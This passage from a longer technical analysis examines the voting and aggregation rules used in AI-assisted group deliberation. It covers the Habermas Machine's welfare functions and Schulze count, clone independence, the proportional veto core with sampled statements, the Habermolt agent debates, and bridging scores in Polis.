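In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues tested whether the choice of welfare function affected how real groups rated the selected statements. Their usual system generated candidate statements and selected among them using utilitarian, Nash or egalitarian welfare. Participants rated their agreement with the selected statements, and the researchers calculated all three kinds of welfare from each group's actual ratings. If selection worked as intended, the utilitarian statements should have had the highest mean rating, the Nash statements the highest product and the egalitarian statements the highest minimum.

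None of these advantages appeared. Comparing three types of statement in pairs on three measures gives nine win rates, and for eight of them the 95 percent confidence interval included an even split. In the ninth, utilitarian statements had higher minimum ratings than egalitarian ones, the opposite of what was expected. This is weak evidence that utilitarian selection is better for the most dissatisfied member, because if there were no true differences and the nine tests were independent, at least one interval would exclude an even split 37 percent of the time.

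The paper shows the win rates only in a chart and doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to tell whether the experiment could have detected a modest effect. An 80 percent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 percent requires nearly 800 independent comparisons, not counting ties. All of the paper's data collection, including training, involved 746 groups with about four questions each, and this experiment was only one of several.

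Any effect of switching between selection rules was also likely to be small. Groups preferred the candidate with the highest mean predicted approval, out of 16, to a random one only about 59 percent of the time, and switching between two rules would probably make less difference than that.

Bakker and colleagues think the three functions may have favored much the same statements. In their main evaluation, utilitarian selection raised the minimum rating as well as the mean. On questions that divided the group, it produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8 percent of rounds, compared with 31.9 percent without selection. In the running example, an additional statement that scored 6 with the majority and 5 with the minority would win under all three functions. Sixteen drafts from one prompt may differ less in whose side they take than in how sensible and well written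 they are, which affects everyone's rating in the same direction.

Mild disagreement would have the same effect. In about half the rounds of the main evaluation, all the participants who took a side began on the same one. Group size matters too. In a group of five, the least satisfied person's score has a fifth of the weight in the mean, so a strong objection lowers the mean noticeably. In a group of 500, one person's objection would barely change the mean but could still determine the minimum.

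Noisy predictions are another plausible cause, and they would distort the minimum most. Suppose five people would all give a statement the same rating, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. The average of the five predictions has a standard deviation 45 percent as large. The lowest prediction has one 67 percent as large, and it is too low by 1.16 of the original standard deviations on average. A system that picks statements by their predicted minimum is therefore partly picking those with no large negative error, and the predicted mean could be a better guide even to the true minimum. Zhong and colleagues propose a more cautious method, which scores each option using the least favorable rewards that are still plausible given the data. This helps avoid choosing an option because of an uncertain prediction.

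Egalitarian selection may also have protected the wrong people because of the free constants, an explanation the paper doesn't consider. Similarity among the candidates seems the most likely main cause, because the main evaluation independently showed the mean and minimum rising together. But the experiment cannot separate this from bad predictions. One could check this from the saved scores by counting how often the three functions select the same statement from the same 16 candidates. If the selections almost always match, the candidates lack variety. If they often differ and people's ratings still show no difference, the predictions are a more likely cause.

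### Weighing one person's points against another's

Tessler and colleagues (2026) object to comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and even perfect predictions would not answer that objection. Economists have disagreed about such comparisons for decades. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", while John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that they were meaningful and defended the utilitarian sum (*Quantifying Inefficiency*, 2024).

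One reply is that a group can agree to count everyone's "strongly agree" equally, much as elections count votes equally without measuring how voters feel. This is a reasonable defense of averaging ratings, but a weaker defense of averaging a reward model's outputs, because nobody gave those numbers. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) raises the possibility that, if people only ever compare pairs, no true numerical reward exists beyond the order of their preferences.

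The way these models determine the size of a gap is also a problem for the mean. The Bradley-Terry model turns a gap into the probability of a choice, so the gap reflects how predictable the choice is, which may have little to do with how much the person cares. Someone who only slightly prefers B to A but always chooses B can get a larger gap than someone who cares deeply but chooses less consistently. In the running example, the majority's preference for A over B is worth three points in total and the minority's preference for B is worth two. If the minority's choices were more predictable and the model widened their gaps by more than half, B would have the higher mean.

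This kind of stretching doesn't change a Nash welfare ranking, because doubling all of one person's scores doubles every statement's product. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025), which deals with giving users priority access to shared resources, defends Nash welfare as a way to combine fairness and efficiency without comparing the size of different people's needs. But the zero points must still be right. A version that Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura introduced in 1979 measures each person's gain from a fixed reference outcome, so neither stretching a person's scores nor adding a constant to them changes the ranking.

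*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) distinguishes comparisons of levels, units and zeros, and each of the three welfare functions relies on a different one.

| Welfare function | What must be meaningful | Change to one person's scores that can alter the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (mean) | Units: a one-point gain is worth the same to everyone | Stretching them |
| Nash (product) | Zeros: each person's scores start from a meaningful zero | Adding a constant |
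| Egalitarian (minimum) | Levels: equal scores mean equal satisfaction | Either |

The Habermas Machine avoids all three assumptions by converting each person's predicted scores into a ranking. Adding a constant to someone's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, doesn't change their ranking. In the *Science* paper, Tessler and colleagues argue that the system is fair because it gives every participant's vote equal weight in the simulated election.

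The drawback of using rankings is that they discard how strongly people feel, even where the predictions are right about it. In the running example, three people rank the statements A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A. The rankings would be the same if the minority scored A, B and C at 6.8, 6.9 and 7 instead of 2, 3 and 4. A system that uses only the rankings cannot distinguish a minority that disagrees with A from one that would be almost equally happy with any of the three.

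## The Schulze vote in the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine turns each participant's predicted scores into a vote by ranking the candidate statements from highest to lowest score. It then discards the scores.

The system counts these votes with the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze first proposed in 1997. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists more than 200 organizations that use it, mostly for internal votes. The Debian software project adopted it in 2003, and the Wikimedia Foundation has used it to elect board members.

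### How the count works

The count starts with a table of how many people prefer each statement to each other one. If one statement beats every other in these head-to-head comparisons, it wins. Voting theorists call it the *Condorcet winner*. The rest of the method deals with groups where no such statement exists. Take five people who rank four statements like this:

| People | Ranking, best to worst |
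|---|---|
| 2 | W, X, Y, Z |
| 1 | X, Y, Z, W |
| 1 | Y, Z, W, X |
| 1 | Z, W, X, Y |

Each cell below gives the number of people who prefer the statement on the left to the one at the top.

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | – | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| **X** | 1 | – | 4 | 3 |
| **Y** | 2 | 1 | – | 4 |
| **Z** | 3 | 2 | 1 | – |

Majorities prefer statement W to X, X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to W. This is a *majority cycle*. Whichever statement the group picks, most people would prefer another.

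The Schulze method resolves the cycle by looking at indirect comparisons. A *path* from one statement to another is a chain of comparisons, such as W over X, X over Y, Y over Z. Its strength is that of its weakest link. If $N(c,d)$ is the number of people who prefer $c$ to $d$, then the strongest path from $a$ to $b$ has strength

$$s(a,b)=\max_{\text{paths } a=c_1,\dots,c_k=b}\ \min_{1\le j<k} N(c_j,c_{j+1})$$

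Statement $a$ defeats $b$ if $s(a,b)>s(b,a)$. Schulze also allows other measures of a link's strength, such as the margin of victory, but they all give the same result when everyone ranks every statement without ties.

W loses to Z directly, 3 to 2. But the path from W through X and Y to Z has three links of strength 4, so its strength is 4. Only Z beats W directly, so every path back to W must end with a link of strength 3 or less. The full set of strongest paths is:

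| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **X** | 3 | – | 4 | 4 |
| **Y** | 3 | 3 | – | 4 |
| **Z** | 3 | 3 | 3 | – |

W defeats everything and wins, although three of the five people prefer Z to it. The method in effect discards the narrowest majority in the cycle. Schulze proves that these path defeats can never form a cycle, so at least one statement is always undefeated, but there may be more than one. With five people and three statements, for example, any majority cycle ends in a tie for first place, and the system needs a separate way to break the tie.

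Most votes in small groups don't reach this step. If five people ranked four statements at random, one statement would beat all the others about 86 percent of the time, and real groups agree more than random ones. Cycles are more likely with 16 candidates, but the standard algorithm finds all the strongest paths among them in 3,360 simple steps, a negligible amount of computation compared with the 80 predictions a language model has to make first.

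### A simulated election and a real one

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method both in the simulated elections that produce the finalists and in the participants' own vote on those finalists. Each of the finalists, usually four, is the winner of a separate simulated election. In the *Science* paper, Tessler and colleagues report that each simulated election has 16 candidates. In their 2026 paper they mention 32, but only as an example of how many such a system might use.

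After the participants give their criticisms, both levels run again, and the reward model takes each person's criticism as input along with their opinion. Each round has four finalists, so over the two rounds 128 candidates enter eight simulated elections and the participants read eight statements. Finally, they say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

### Why near-copies matter

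Sixteen drafts from one prompt are likely to include several that make the same proposal in slightly different words. Tessler and colleagues say they prevented exact duplicates but did nothing else to vary the drafts. Under many voting rules, the number of near-copies can determine the result.

In the running example, three people rank the statements A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A. Suppose the generator writes three versions of A and each of the three majority members prefers a different one. Under *plurality*, where the statement with the most first places wins, C wins with two votes, although three of the five people rank it last.

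Near-copies can also help a statement. The *Borda count* gives a statement one point for every statement a voter ranks below it. A originally wins with 6 points to B's 5 and C's 4. If a copy of B is added and everyone ranks it just below B, A has 9 points and B has 10, so B wins even though nobody has changed how they rank A, B and C.

The Schulze method avoids both results because it has *clone independence*, a property that the economist Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. Candidates are *clones* if every voter ranks them next to each other, in any order. A rule has this property if deleting a clone never changes whether one of the clones wins or, if none does, which other candidate wins. In the first case above, every version of A beats C by 3 to 2, so one of them wins. In the second, A still beats every other candidate.

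Tessler and colleagues chose a rule with this property so that very similar statements would not split the vote. How often the generator repeats an idea may depend on its training or the prompt's wording, and the designers did not want that to decide which statement won.

Clone independence doesn't ensure that the best of the clones wins. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, study a stricter property that also governs which clone should win. They examine several common clone-independent rules, including Schulze, and find that most lack it. This can matter when two drafts of a statement differ by one word that somebody cares about, though it may matter little if the drafts are interchangeable.

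### Copies that are not quite exact

Whether two statements are clones depends on how people rank them, not on how similar their texts are. If even one person ranks a third statement between two near-copies, they are not clones and the guarantee no longer applies. Chooi and colleagues call the property "brittle" for this reason.

The cycle example already contains a pair of near-copies, W and X. Four of the five people rank them next to each other, and the fifth puts them at opposite ends. With X on the ballot, W wins outright. Without X, the path from W to Z has to go through Y alone and its strength drops from 4 to 3, so W only ties with Y.

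Delemazure (2026) proves in *Independence of Approximate Clones* that the problem can persist in large groups even when nearly everyone ranks the two copies together. With four or more candidates, deleting one copy can change the Schulze result no matter how small the share of voters who separate the copies. In one version of the election used in the proof, 987 of 1,000 voters rank candidates *a* and *b* next to each other, and *a* wins. Deleting *b* makes *c* the winner, while deleting *a* instead makes *d* the winner. Candidate *c* beats *a* head to head, and *a* wins the full election only because it has a stronger path to *c* through *b*.

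This can't happen when one candidate beats all the others, because at least one of the two copies must then be a loser, and deleting a loser leaves the winner in place. The proof therefore shows that it can happen, but not that it is common. Delemazure also looked at 2,581 real votes from the Habermas Machine experiments, each with five people ranking four statements. In 36.5 percent of them, at least one pair of statements were exact clones, compared with 17.3 percent for random rankings. This may be because the statements were similar, or because many groups nearly agreed on the whole order, since two neighboring statements in a unanimous ranking count as clones however different they are.

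Delemazure then checked how often the result stayed the same when one statement in a pair was deleted. If the deleted statement had won, a win for the other statement in the pair counted as the same result. Delemazure did not test Schulze, but expects it to behave much like Ranked Pairs, another clone-independent rule based on head-to-head comparisons.

| Rule | Exact clones | Near-clones (one person in five ranks them apart) |
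|---|---|---|
| Ranked Pairs | 100% | 83% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% |

A clone-independent rule is more robust to near-copies in practice, by 10 to 12 percentage points, but far from immune. Many of its failures are mild, since in 96 percent of the near-clone pairs at least one of the two statements could be removed without changing the result.

These figures come from people ranking four finalists, but most of the copies are in the simulated elections, which have 16 candidates. Exact clones should be rarer there. On average, two statements are adjacent in half of all rankings of four candidates, but in only an eighth of rankings of 16. Two near-copies will have similar predicted scores, but with so many candidates, another statement's score can easily fall between them for at least one person.

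### The objection that a bare majority takes everything

In the running example, A beats both B and C by 3 to 2. There is no cycle, so the paths don't change the outcome, and A wins even if the majority prefers it only slightly and the minority objects strongly. Whenever three people in a group of five rank the same statement first, the other two people's rankings can't change which statement wins.

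Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method is "inherently majoritarian" and so a poor tool for finding common ground. It always elects a Condorcet winner if one exists. It also satisfies the *mutual majority criterion*, which means that if more than half the voters prefer every statement in some set to every statement outside it, the winner comes from that set. Tessler and colleagues did find that minority opinions influenced the text of the group statements, but Chooi and colleagues reply that this holds only on average, and they want a guarantee that covers every deliberation.

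The two levels of voting can make the problem worse. Suppose each batch of 16 contains statements like A, B and C, and the reward model predicts everyone's ranking correctly. A statement like A wins all four simulated elections, so the participants choose among four versions of A. They can't choose a compromise like B, even if discussion has made the majority more generous.

Bare majorities also make the outcome sensitive to prediction errors. If the model wrongly predicts that one majority member prefers B to A, B beats A by 3 to 2 and wins. This error helps the minority, but an equally small one could hurt the minority in another group.

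A defender of the method can reply that any choice disappoints someone. Schulze says a good method should keep the number of "overruled" voters low, and choosing B instead of A would overrule three people to satisfy two. B looks like the better compromise largely because we know the scores, and the designers had reasons not to trust comparisons of scores between people.

That defense is incomplete, because the designers can reject comparing scores without adopting majority rule. Chooi and colleagues propose a replacement that also uses only rankings but protects minorities by giving each coalition veto power that grows with its size.

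The designers' reply has to be inferred from what they wrote before the objection appeared. They claim that every participant's vote has equal weight, which is true of the count, but the same two people could still lose every time. Their stronger point, made in the 2026 paper, is that the voting rule is a "transparent lever" that developers could adjust to amplify minority voices. Because the generator and the reward model are separate from the count, a developer could replace the Schulze method without retraining either. However, the experiments used Schulze throughout, and a different rule would select different statements.

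Chooi and colleagues also think clone independence is the wrong goal. They imagine a generator that produces 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If people see the neutral statements as interchangeable, a clone-independent rule treats them as a single candidate, so a slight majority that prefers the insult can make it win. Chooi and colleagues take the insult's rarity among the generated statements as evidence that it is a fringe position, and they think a minority should be able to block it.

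The disagreement is about whether the voting rule should consider how often the generator produces each position. The designers intended the rule to ignore these frequencies, which is right if they reflect only the generator's habits. But if they show which positions are reasonable and which are fringe, ignoring them throws away useful information. Using them, however, gives the generator real power over the outcome, and Chooi and colleagues accept that its distribution of statements would have to be broadly acceptable to the voters. If the generator wrote 99 versions of the majority's view, for example, its output would be a poor standard for judging what the minority may block.

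### Habermolt: agents write the candidates and vote on them

Habermolt, the website where AI agents debate on their users' behalf, keeps the Schulze count but has no central generator. Any agent can read all the opinions in a debate and submit a candidate statement if an important position seems to be missing. Every agent then ranks the whole pool. Here, clone independence also prevents an agent from improving its statement's chances by submitting exact clones of it.

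Habermolt's debates have no rounds and can stay open indefinitely, so new statements keep arriving after agents have voted. The Schulze method as Habermolt uses it needs complete rankings, so the site inserts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking, recalculates the winner, and lets agents move the statement later. The new statement therefore beats any statement that most agents rank in their lower half before any agent has assessed it, although Low and colleagues call the middle an unbiased starting position. They report exactly one ranking per agent in each debate. If this means that agents never ranked again, many of these provisional votes became permanent.

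By May 2026 the site had hosted 140 debates with 159 agents. Low and colleagues took ten of the debates and compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods. Their baseline was a statement that one language model wrote after reading all the opinions. For each agent, two other models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether the method's statement or the baseline represented that agent better, based on its opinion and its profile of the user. The judges also rated how *actionable* each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for a drafted policy. Four of the methods are enough to show the pattern:

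| How the statement was produced | Win rate against baseline (GPT / Claude) | Actionability (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank, Schulze picks | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same statements and rankings, Bradley-Terry picks | 57% / 88% | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model writes 15 candidates, agents rank, Bradley-Terry picks | 24% / 36% | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| One model writes a single statement, with instructions to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

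In the Bradley-Terry rows, the researchers fitted one score per statement to all the pairwise preferences in the rankings and chose the statement with the highest score. Replacing Schulze with this method made little difference. Who wrote the candidate statements seems to have mattered much more, but Habermolt's agents also wrote and ranked their statements over several weeks, which may explain part of the difference.

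Low and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between how representative a statement is and how actionable it is. A statement that says who must do what, and by when, gives some agents a reason to reject it, while one that stays close to the views everybody shares tends to be vague. The actionability scores fit this account, but the size of the trade-off is unclear because the judges disagreed so much about representation. On that measure, the specific statement beat the baseline 87 percent of the time with Claude as the judge and 26 percent with GPT.

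No users took part in this comparison, so the results show which statements language models predicted would suit the agents' profiles. The site lets users correct their agents' actions and emails them each week about the action most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site and had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one.

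## Veto rights for minorities among sampled statements

Chooi and colleagues would replace the Schulze method with a rule that gives each coalition vetoes in proportion to its size. Two people in a group of five should together be able to veto nearly 40 percent of the statements.

The idea goes back to a procedure the economist Dennis Mueller proposed in 1978 for decisions about public spending. Each person adds a proposal to a list that includes the status quo, and people then take turns striking out the remaining option they like least. Nobody gets their worst option, but the order of the turns can change the result, and there must be exactly one more option than there are people. Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, removed both limitations by giving the vetoes to coalitions. A coalition here is any set of people whose rankings agree on the relevant point, whether or not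 they organize or know about one another.

### How a coalition blocks a statement

In a group of $n$ people with $m$ statements, Moulin gives a coalition $T$ the power to veto

$$v(T)=\left\lceil \frac{m\,|T|}{n}\right\rceil-1$$

statements, where $|T|$ is the number of people in the coalition and the brackets mean rounding up. The coalition blocks a statement if all its members prefer the same set of other statements to it, and they have enough vetoes to strike out everything outside that set. Chooi and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a condition on the size of the preferred set $S$:

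$$\frac{|S|}{m}>1-\frac{|T|}{n}$$

So 30 percent of the group can block a statement if they all agree that more than 70 percent of the statements are better. The *proportional veto core* is the set of statements that no coalition blocks. In the running example, three people rank the statements A, B, C and two rank them C, B, A:

| Statement | Coalition | What it prefers | Share of statements | Share it needs | Blocked? |
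|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Minority (2 of 5) | B and C | 2/3 | More than 3/5 | Yes |
| B | Majority (3 of 5) | A | 1/3 | More than 2/5 | No |
| B | Minority (2 of 5) | C | 1/3 | More than 3/5 | No |
| C | Majority (3 of 5) | A and B | 2/3 | More than 2/5 | Yes |

Only B survives. Nash welfare also selected B, but it needed everyone's scores, and the core needs only rankings.

To block a statement, a coalition's members must agree on an alternative they all prefer. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) gives an example of why this condition is needed. All five people in the running example prefer another statement to B, but the majority prefers A and the minority prefers C. If they could still block B together, no statement would be left.

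Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one statement. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) explains that he also proved that vetoes based only on a coalition's size can't rule out more statements and still guarantee that at least one remains. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026) extends the guarantee to choosing several winners, and *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (2026) extends it to producing a ranking.

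This protection reduces the majority's power. Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, calculate how large a group must be to ensure that one of its $k$ favorite candidates wins. More than half of the voters is enough under Schulze, but the veto core requires more than $(m-k)/m$ of them, where $m$ is the number of candidates. With three statements, the majority would need more than two-thirds of the group to force the choice of A, and it has only 60 percent. Kondratev and Ianovski (2024), in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, prove that no rule that always picks from the core can also always elect a candidate whom a majority ranks first.

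Like Schulze, the core ignores how strongly people feel. The minority can block A even if it likes A almost as much as C. A statement can also survive without anyone endorsing it, because the core only rules out statements that are bad compared with the others on offer. If the majority rated A, B and C at 7, 2 and 1, and the minority rated them at 1, 2 and 7, B would again be the only survivor, although all five people disagree with it.

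When a model fills in the rankings, the protection also depends on its predictions. If the reward model wrongly predicts that one minority member prefers A to B, the two minority members no longer appear to agree that B is better, so they can't block A. Four people now appear to prefer A to B, which is enough to block B, so A wins instead of B. People whose preferences the model predicts poorly can therefore lose their veto without knowing it.

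In the Habermas Machine, with 16 drafts and five people, Moulin's formula gives one person three vetoes and two people acting together six. With four finalists, one person has no veto and two people together have one. A lone dissenter would therefore have veto power only in the simulated elections, where the reward model votes on their behalf, and would depend entirely on its predictions.

### An unlimited supply of statements

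Sixteen drafts are a tiny sample of what a generator could write, and a statement that survives among them might not survive among a larger number. Chooi and colleagues therefore define the core over everything the generator could produce. They replace the share of statements on a list with $\mu(S)$, the probability that the next statement the generator writes belongs to the set $S$. A coalition $T$ now *ε-blocks* a statement if all its members prefer every statement in $S$ to it and

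$$\mu(S)>1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\varepsilon$$

The small number ε makes blocking slightly harder. Without it, the core could be empty when the supply of statements is infinite. For example, if everyone preferred each statement in an endless series to the one before, everyone together would block each statement in favor of the next, however rarely the generator writes the next one. Chooi and colleagues prove that with any ε above zero, the statements nobody can block always make up at least a share ε of the generator's output.

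They also use ε to measure common ground. A statement's *critical ε* is the smallest ε at which no coalition blocks it. If the generator writes A, B and C equally often, B's critical ε is 0. For A it is $2/3-3/5$, or about 0.07, and for C it is $2/3-2/5$, or about 0.27. C does worse because a larger coalition objects to it. Roughly, the critical ε is the share of the population a blocking coalition would have to lose before it could no longer block the statement.

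### Who controls the supply of statements

Suppose we add an exact copy of A to the running example, and everyone treats the two copies as equal. The majority prefers both copies to B, and they make up half of the four statements. Since 1/2 exceeds 2/5, the majority blocks B. The minority still prefers B and C to A, but these are now only half of the statements, which is less than 3/5, so A and its copy survive.

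This happens because Moulin's formula gives the majority a second veto when there are four statements instead of three. The majority can then strike out both B and C, while the minority still has only one veto and can't remove both copies of A. Schulze isn't affected because it is independent of clones.

In general, a faction can ensure that the winner comes from a set of statements it prefers to all others if its share of the voters plus the set's share of the statements exceeds 100 percent. Even a minority can do this. If the pool contains A, B and four copies of C, the minority's favorite, then C makes up two-thirds of the pool. The two minority members can then block both A and B, and the majority can't block C. A biased generator can therefore decide the outcome in favor of the side whose statements it overproduces.

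If the generator writes 99 neutral statements and one insult, a slight majority could elect the insult under Schulze. The veto core lets any group larger than 1 percent of the voters block it, provided its members prefer the neutral statements. But if the generator writes 99 insults and one neutral statement, blocking the insults in favor of the neutral statement takes more than 99 percent of the voters. The veto core therefore gives a minority very little protection when the generator mostly writes attacks.

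The developer shapes the generator's output by training and prompting the model. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments saw only four finalists per round, so they would have had little chance of noticing if the drafts from which those were chosen were skewed.

Chooi and colleagues suggest that statements could come from a base model, which has only learned to predict text, because such models seem more politically moderate than those with further training. The statements could also come from a model that a developer has fine-tuned for the purpose, or from a model writing from the point of view of a voter drawn at random.

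The third option can bring back majority rule, even though it sounds the fairest. If each majority member's statement were a version of A and each minority member's a version of C, 60 percent of the voters would prefer 60 percent of the statements, and A would win. Chooi and colleagues prove a similar result for a generator that writes each statement in proportion to how much people value it. If a majority ranks a statement first and that statement has more than half of the total value, it is the only one that survives. They present this as a way to account for the strength of preferences, but it means the minority's protection depends on the generator also writing compromises.

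Adding bad statements can also change the core. Kondratev and Ianovski use the same rankings as the running example and add a fourth option that everyone ranks last. The minority's preferred statements, B and C, are now only half of the total, so A returns to the core alongside B. The same would happen with a generator that writes A, B and C equally often if a tenth of its output were drafts that everyone ranked last.

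This makes the choice among survivors important. When many people rank a few candidates at random, the core contains about half of them on average, so a system usually needs a further rule to pick one. Chooi and colleagues suggest taking the survivor with the highest Borda score. With the useless fourth option included, A has 11 Borda points and B has 10, so this rule picks A, and the minority loses its protection because of a statement that nobody wanted.

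*Veto by consumption*, a rule that Ianovski and Kondratev study, avoids this. Each statement starts with the same capacity, and everyone uses up their lowest-ranked remaining statement at the same speed. When a statement runs out, the people who were using it up move on to their next lowest. The last statement to run out wins. In the running example C runs out first, then A, and B wins. Adding an option that everyone ranks last doesn't change this, because that option runs out before anyone starts on the others. But adding a copy of A still changes the winner to A, because the minority then has twice as much of A to use up.

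### Striking out statements in turn

A system can't list every statement a generator might write, and it may not be able to question every member of a large population, so Chooi and colleagues' algorithm samples both statements and people. It takes a number of statements from the generator, then repeatedly draws a person at random and strikes out the remaining statement that person likes least, until one statement is left.

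No coalition of the people drawn can block the winner. Let $T$ be such a coalition, counting a person once for each time the algorithm drew them. Each member struck out a statement while the winner was still available, so they must have liked that statement less than the winner. The statements that everyone in $T$ prefers to the winner therefore include neither the $|T|$ statements they struck out nor the winner itself. If the algorithm began with $\tau$ statements, the coalition prefers at most $\tau-|T|-1$ of them to the winner, which is too few to block it.

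The sampled people must also be representative of the population, and the sampled statements of the generator's output, but small samples often aren't. If the algorithm starts with one copy each of A, B and C, it makes only two strikes, and B wins only if one comes from each side, which happens 48 percent of the time. If it starts with 300 statements that the generator draws at random from the same three, B wins about 96 percent of the time.

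Chooi and colleagues prove that about $1/\varepsilon^2$ statements and the same number of strikes are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. The number depends on ε and the acceptable risk of failure, but not on the size of the population or the number of possible statements. For an ε of 0.1 and a 5 percent risk of failure, their conservative formula gives roughly 10,800 statements. No person could pick their least favorite from so many. The algorithm also works with comparisons between two statements, but finding one person's least favorite would take 10,799 of them, so a reward model would have to do most of the judging.

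A far smaller sample would probably contain a statement that no coalition ε-blocks. For the same ε and risk, 30 statements are enough. Identifying that statement takes much more work, and Chooi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case.

The proof uses a generator that writes only two statements, each preferred by half the population. The statement it writes more often is the only one that survives if its share is just over $1/2+\varepsilon$. Six samples will almost always include both statements, but if the shares are 51 and 49 percent, it takes nearly 7,000 samples to tell which is more common with 95 percent confidence. A similar problem arises when the generator writes the two equally often but the population is split slightly unevenly. Producing more drafts is therefore an easy way to get a good statement into the pool, but it doesn't identify which one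 is good.

### A test with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on six political topics. They used synthetic personas, invented descriptions of people with details such as age, job, religion and political views, chosen to reflect the diversity of the US population. In each run, GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote one statement from the point of view of each of 100 adult personas, then ranked all 100 statements as each persona. The researchers applied each voting rule to only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, but measured the winner's critical ε against all 100 of each.

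The table gives the mean critical ε for the three most polarizing topics. The last column gives the share of abortion runs in which the winner was in the full core, meaning its critical ε was 0.

| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare | In the core (abortion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 | 95% |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 | 88% |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 | 75% |
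| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 | 58% |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0158 | 45% |

Veto by consumption was bound to do well, because it always picks from the core of the sample it is given. The more useful finding is that 20 voters and 20 statements were nearly always enough, far fewer than the worst-case formula requires. Schulze's mean on abortion was about 13 times higher, but it still chose a statement from the core in three-quarters of the runs, and its majoritarian bias led to few serious failures here. The prompt asked every persona for a "bridging statement" that would find common ground. This may have helped, because the pool probably contained more compromises than people would write if asked only for their own views.

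The researchers also asked GPT models to write a new statement instead of choosing an existing one. This worked fairly well for mixed groups. On abortion, a model given only the topic had a mean critical ε of 0.0103, about the same as Schulze, and a model also given the 20 voters' personas scored 0.0030.

The results were much worse when all the voters were conservative. On abortion, the model given only the topic scored 0.2775, worse than the 0.1751 for a randomly chosen statement. Giving the model the personas reduced this to 0.1065, still far above the 0.0013 for veto by consumption. The results varied by topic, and on healthcare the model without personas scored only 0.0050.

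The same model scored only 0.0185 on abortion for an all-progressive group, even though Chooi and colleagues had expected generated statements to suit any ideologically skewed group poorly. They reasoned that developers train these models to suit the general population. One explanation for the gap between progressive and conservative groups is that the model's middle-ground statements on abortion are closer to progressive views. Another is that GPT-5 mini exaggerates conservative views when it plays a conservative voter. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because a language model generated both the statements and the reactions to them.

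The simulated rankings also depended on how the researchers asked for them. When GPT-5 mini scored all the statements at once, its rankings were sometimes almost exactly the reverse of the order in which the statements were presented. Chooi and colleagues avoided this by having it repeatedly pick its ten favorites and ten least favorites from the remaining statements. That removed most of the effect of order, but it doesn't ensure that a persona ranks statements as a real person would. Such errors matter especially for vetoes, because a coalition can block a statement only if its members agree on a large set of better ones. The model will overstate conservatives' blocking power if it gives them all similar rankings, and understate a minority's if it misses a concern that its members share.

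Chooi and colleagues found the same order of rules in several sets of real rankings, including those from the Habermas Machine experiments. Among the standard rules, Borda came closest to the core and plurality was furthest from it. In the Habermas Machine's groups of five, any two people could block a finalist that they both ranked last. But participants ranked only the four winners of simulated Schulze elections, so these data can't show whether a statement that would have suited the minority better had already lost.

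## Rewards for agreement across opposing groups: Polis, Community Notes and Supernotes

The veto core protects any coalition whose members rank statements alike, whereas a *bridging score* depends on an estimate of who usually disagrees with whom. The score is high only for statements that people on both sides approve of, so stronger approval from one side does little to make up for rejection by the other.

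### Scoring groups instead of people

Polis promotes statements that win agreement across its clusters of like-minded voters, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, call *group-informed consensus*. The score for a statement $s$ is a product with one factor per cluster:

$$G(s)=\prod_{g}\frac{a_g(s)+1}{n_g(s)+2}$$

Here $n_g(s)$ is the number of people in cluster $g$ who voted on the statement and $a_g(s)$ is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 act as two imaginary votes in each cluster, one for and one against. If only two people in a cluster have voted on a statement and both agreed, that cluster's factor is 3/4 instead of 1, so a statement can't get a perfect score from a handful of votes.

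Konya and colleagues used a simpler score when they drafted policies for AI assistants with Remesh. They divided participants into demographic groups and scored each response by its support in the group that supported it least.

Suppose 100 people vote on three statements about speed limits, and their votes show a cluster of 70 and a cluster of 30.

| Statement | Agree in large cluster | Agree in small cluster | Overall | Polis score | Minimum |
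|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the limit on every town road | 68 (97%) | 6 (20%) | **74%** | 0.21 | 20% |
| Lower the limit near schools | 56 (80%) | 15 (50%) | 71% | **0.40** | 50% |
| Enforce existing limits near schools | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 60% | 0.35 | **60%** |

The first statement has the most support overall, but it ranks below the evenly supported third statement under both bridging scores. The two scores produce different winners because the product resembles Nash welfare and the minimum resembles egalitarian welfare, with groups in place of individuals. Both scores avoid one problem those welfare functions had with a reward model's outputs, because the share of people who agree has a natural zero.

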